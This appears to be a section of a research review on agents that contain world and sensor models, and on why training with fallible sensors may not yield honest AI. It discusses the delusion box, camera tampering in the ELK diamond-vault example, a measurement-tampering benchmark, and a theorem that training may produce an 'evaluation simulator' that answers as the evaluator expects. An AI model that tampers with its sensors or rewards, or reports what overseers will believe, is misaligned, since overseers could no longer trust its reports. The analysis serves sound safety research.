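A related result concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider goals made up of several steps, such as reaching one state and then another. Suppose an agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, for every goal of up to n steps. Its choices then determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

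√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the true probability is 50%, n is 101 and δ is 10%, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points. With n at 10,001, it is at most 0.75 points.

The proof again uses the point at which an agent's choice switches. Suppose a robot can choose between trying to have at most k of its next 100 grasps succeed and trying to have more than k succeed. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 70, it is acting as if each grasp has about a 70% chance of success. The proof doesn't apply to agents that care only about the result of their next action, because they can act optimally without their choices revealing these probabilities.

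In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered an accurate model from agents that completely failed at some goals. The method therefore works under weaker assumptions than the proof's, at least in a small environment.

This result does not cover sensors, because it assumes that the agent always observes the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption but recovers only how the world changes, not how observations depend on it. In the proof, an optimal agent can choose its first action carefully and then act at random, ignoring its sensors, and it can achieve its goal without knowing that it has.

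Cifuentes adds that the result fails if the goals are about observations instead of the real state. If every state looks the same, for example, an agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the world behind its observations. An agent with goals about its observations might also have a reason to change what it observes.

### Preferring the reading to the world

Suppose an agent can distinguish "the diamond is there" from "the camera shows a diamond". If its reward depends on the camera, it may try to keep a diamond on camera and neglect the diamond itself. On this view, giving an agent a sensor model is risky, because the agent could use it to get a good reading without a good result.

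The argument has a well-known form from 2011. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others it likes. Consider an agent whose reward arrives as part of its observations and can be at most 1 per step. Outside the box it has to earn the reward, so it averages less than 1. Inside, it can set the reward to 1 at every step. If it averages 0.7 outside, then over 1,000 steps it collects 700 outside and 1,000 inside, so it would choose the box even if getting in took 200 steps. (These figures are invented.)

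*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts that Ring and Orseau reached the same conclusion for two other kinds of agent. One tries to reach a goal as quickly as possible, and the box can make it appear to have done so. The other tries to predict its observations correctly, and the box can make them easy to predict. The paper notes that these arguments look formal but are not complete proofs.

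Only the knowledge-seeking agent did not consistently choose the box. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that such an agent may learn more from a world it can't predict than from a program it supplied itself, unless the program can produce truly random observations.

An agent that uses the box is in effect spoofing its own sensors, and it need not be deceived, despite the box's name. It can know that its observations are false and still prefer them, because its objective depends only on what it observes. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a hypothetical self-driving car that stops driving because a bug it found in its GPS receiver lets it appear to be at its destination.

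### The diamond in the vault

A later version of the problem adds people who rely on the same sensors. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine training a model to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program then uses the model to search for actions whose predicted pictures people like. Some of those actions may tamper with the cameras, so that the pictures look good regardless of what has happened.

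In their best-known example, described in *Consider trying the ELK contest*, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault by operating traps and other controls. Its trainers watch through cameras and want it to truthfully report whether a robber has taken the diamond, but the robber or the AI may have tampered with the cameras. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the vault into a test for language models, using short programs that could remove a diamond and falsify the measurements meant to show whether it was still there.

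Here are two plans with invented probabilities:

| Plan | Diamond still there | Camera shows a diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | 90% | 90% |
| Tamper with the camera | 30% | 99% |

A planner that scores plans by the camera picture will choose to tamper, even if nobody gives it a separate sensor model. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the model has to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues say that the model then "knows" the camera is unreliable, even though nothing in the picture reveals it. Training a model to predict its sensors very accurately may therefore be enough to create the knowledge that the objection is about.

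### Changing the objective

The natural reply is that the problem is the objective, not the sensor model. A planner that scored the same two plans by the first column would guard the vault.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) separates the two columns formally. It writes the reward an agent observes as

r = d(ř)

where ř is the true reward and d describes what has happened to the reward sensor on the way. If the sensor works, d leaves the reward unchanged. If the agent has altered the sensor to always report 1, then r is 1 for every value of ř. An agent that maximises r has a reason to alter d, whereas an agent that maximises ř does not.

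*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes scoring outcomes by the agent's model of the world instead of by its observations. Such an agent would refuse the delusion box because its current model predicts that using the box would not improve the real world. But it can make that prediction only if its model distinguishes the world from its sensor readings. An agent that equated the diamond with its picture could not pursue the right objective, even if its designers specified that objective perfectly.

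An agent without a sensor model could still learn to tamper with its sensors. The car could trigger the GPS bug by accident, get rewarded, and learn to repeat whatever triggered it. A sensor model does make an agent better at tampering, since it can plan the change instead of finding it by luck. The objection is therefore a good reason not to reward an agent for readings it can influence, but a weak reason to deny it a sensor model.

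*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this approach needs an accurate model of the environment, but points out that an agent with an inaccurate one will fail in much simpler ways. For example, it might mistake a pistol for a hair dryer and shoot itself. That is fair, but even if a trained network has an accurate model, somebody has to find the part of it that represents the diamond, or teach the agent what to care about through rewards. If the trainers see the vault only through cameras, their rewards depend on the cameras too.

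They could instead ask the agent whether the diamond is there. To report that the diamond is gone although the camera still shows it, the agent has to distinguish what the camera shows from what is there, which is the same distinction that tampering relies on. The problem is then training the agent to answer honestly.

### Truthful answers and honest ones

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most likely. Their example is a football referee who has to rely on linesmen. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee follows a mistaken call, the decision is honest but not truthful.

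Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but believes that somebody has bribed them and disallows a goal when they correctly signal that it should stand. This decision is also honest but false, and the cause is a bad model of the linesmen, who act as the referee's sensors. Too much doubt here has the same effect as too little doubt about a jammed gauge.

Friedl and colleagues use the 2024 theorem to prove that true and honest answers coincide for agents that are capable enough and have enough information. Such an agent has learned a nearly correct causal model, so if its observations leave only one possible answer, it will also consider that answer the most likely. Rewarding true answers then amounts to rewarding honest ones, provided that whoever gives the rewards knows the truth.

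### The impossibility theorem

An evaluator can reward only what it believes to be true. In the weather example, the evaluator is the second station. An agent could earn a perfect score in training by reporting its best guess about either the wind or what the second station will show. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that predicts the station's reading an evaluation simulator.

Suppose the second station is never wrong during training, but a later ice storm freezes both gauges at "no wind". The agent can still tell from its other measurements that the wind is blowing.

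| Situation | Wind | Second station shows | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, windy day | Yes | Wind | "Windy" | "Windy" |
| Training, calm day | No | No wind | "Calm" | "Calm" |
| Ice storm | Yes | No wind | "Windy" | "Calm" |

The agents give the same answers throughout training, so no reward based on those answers can distinguish them. Their answers differ only when a common-mode failure affects both stations. The simulator's model of the sensors is no worse than the other agent's. It includes the fact that ice has frozen the second gauge, and the simulator uses that fact to predict the gauge's incorrect reading.

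The theorem generalises this. It assumes the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions. It also assumes the training method is "indifferent" between agents that perform perfectly in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. The method may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent, so training of this kind cannot guarantee honesty, even with perfect feedback.

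The conclusion is stronger if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. Suppose the second gauge had regularly frozen in training and the agent could tell when. Every agent that maximised its reward would then answer "calm" on those days, even when it was windy. This stronger conclusion also depends on the conditions of the 2024 theorem. Mistakes that nobody can predict do less harm, because the agent may still do best by reporting what it believes.

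### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem shows only that training may produce a simulator. It gives no probability for that outcome, and it doesn't rule out getting an honest agent by luck. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* also argues, less formally, that the training gives the AI no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they already believe.

The proof rests mostly on the assumption of indifference, which is that training might produce any agent with a perfect score. One of those agents is a simulator, so the conclusion follows almost at once. The proof is useful because it shows exactly what a solution has to change. Real training methods may not be indifferent. Honest answers might be easier to learn than predictions of what an evaluator will believe, but they might also be harder. Friedl and colleagues don't measure this, and developers would need evidence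 that training favors honest answers before relying on it.

Better checks help, but the theorem still applies. When trainers open the vault, they can reward true answers about the diamond. They could also check the agent's answers with a sensor whose readings it never sees. But as long as the checks could fail in some situation outside training, an agent that predicts their results could still earn a perfect score.

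The theorem also covers a fairly narrow kind of question, in which the agent names one value and gives no probability. It assumes that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, so the agent's concept of wind matches theirs. Friedl and colleagues note that without shared concepts it is hard even to define an honest answer. The theorem also assumes that the agent always knows what its instruments read, even if the readings are wrong. Allowing probabilities would not solve the problem by itself, because computing a measure such as the Brier score requires knowing what really happened.

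Friedl and colleagues suggest that some of the feedback could come from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal workings, instead of from the agent's answers. In the ice storm example, a researcher would look for signs that the network represents the wind as blowing while it answers "calm". This works only if the network represents the wind and the gauge separately, in a form that people can find and read. The causal model theorems don't guarantee that, because they show only that the information is present in the agent's behaviour.
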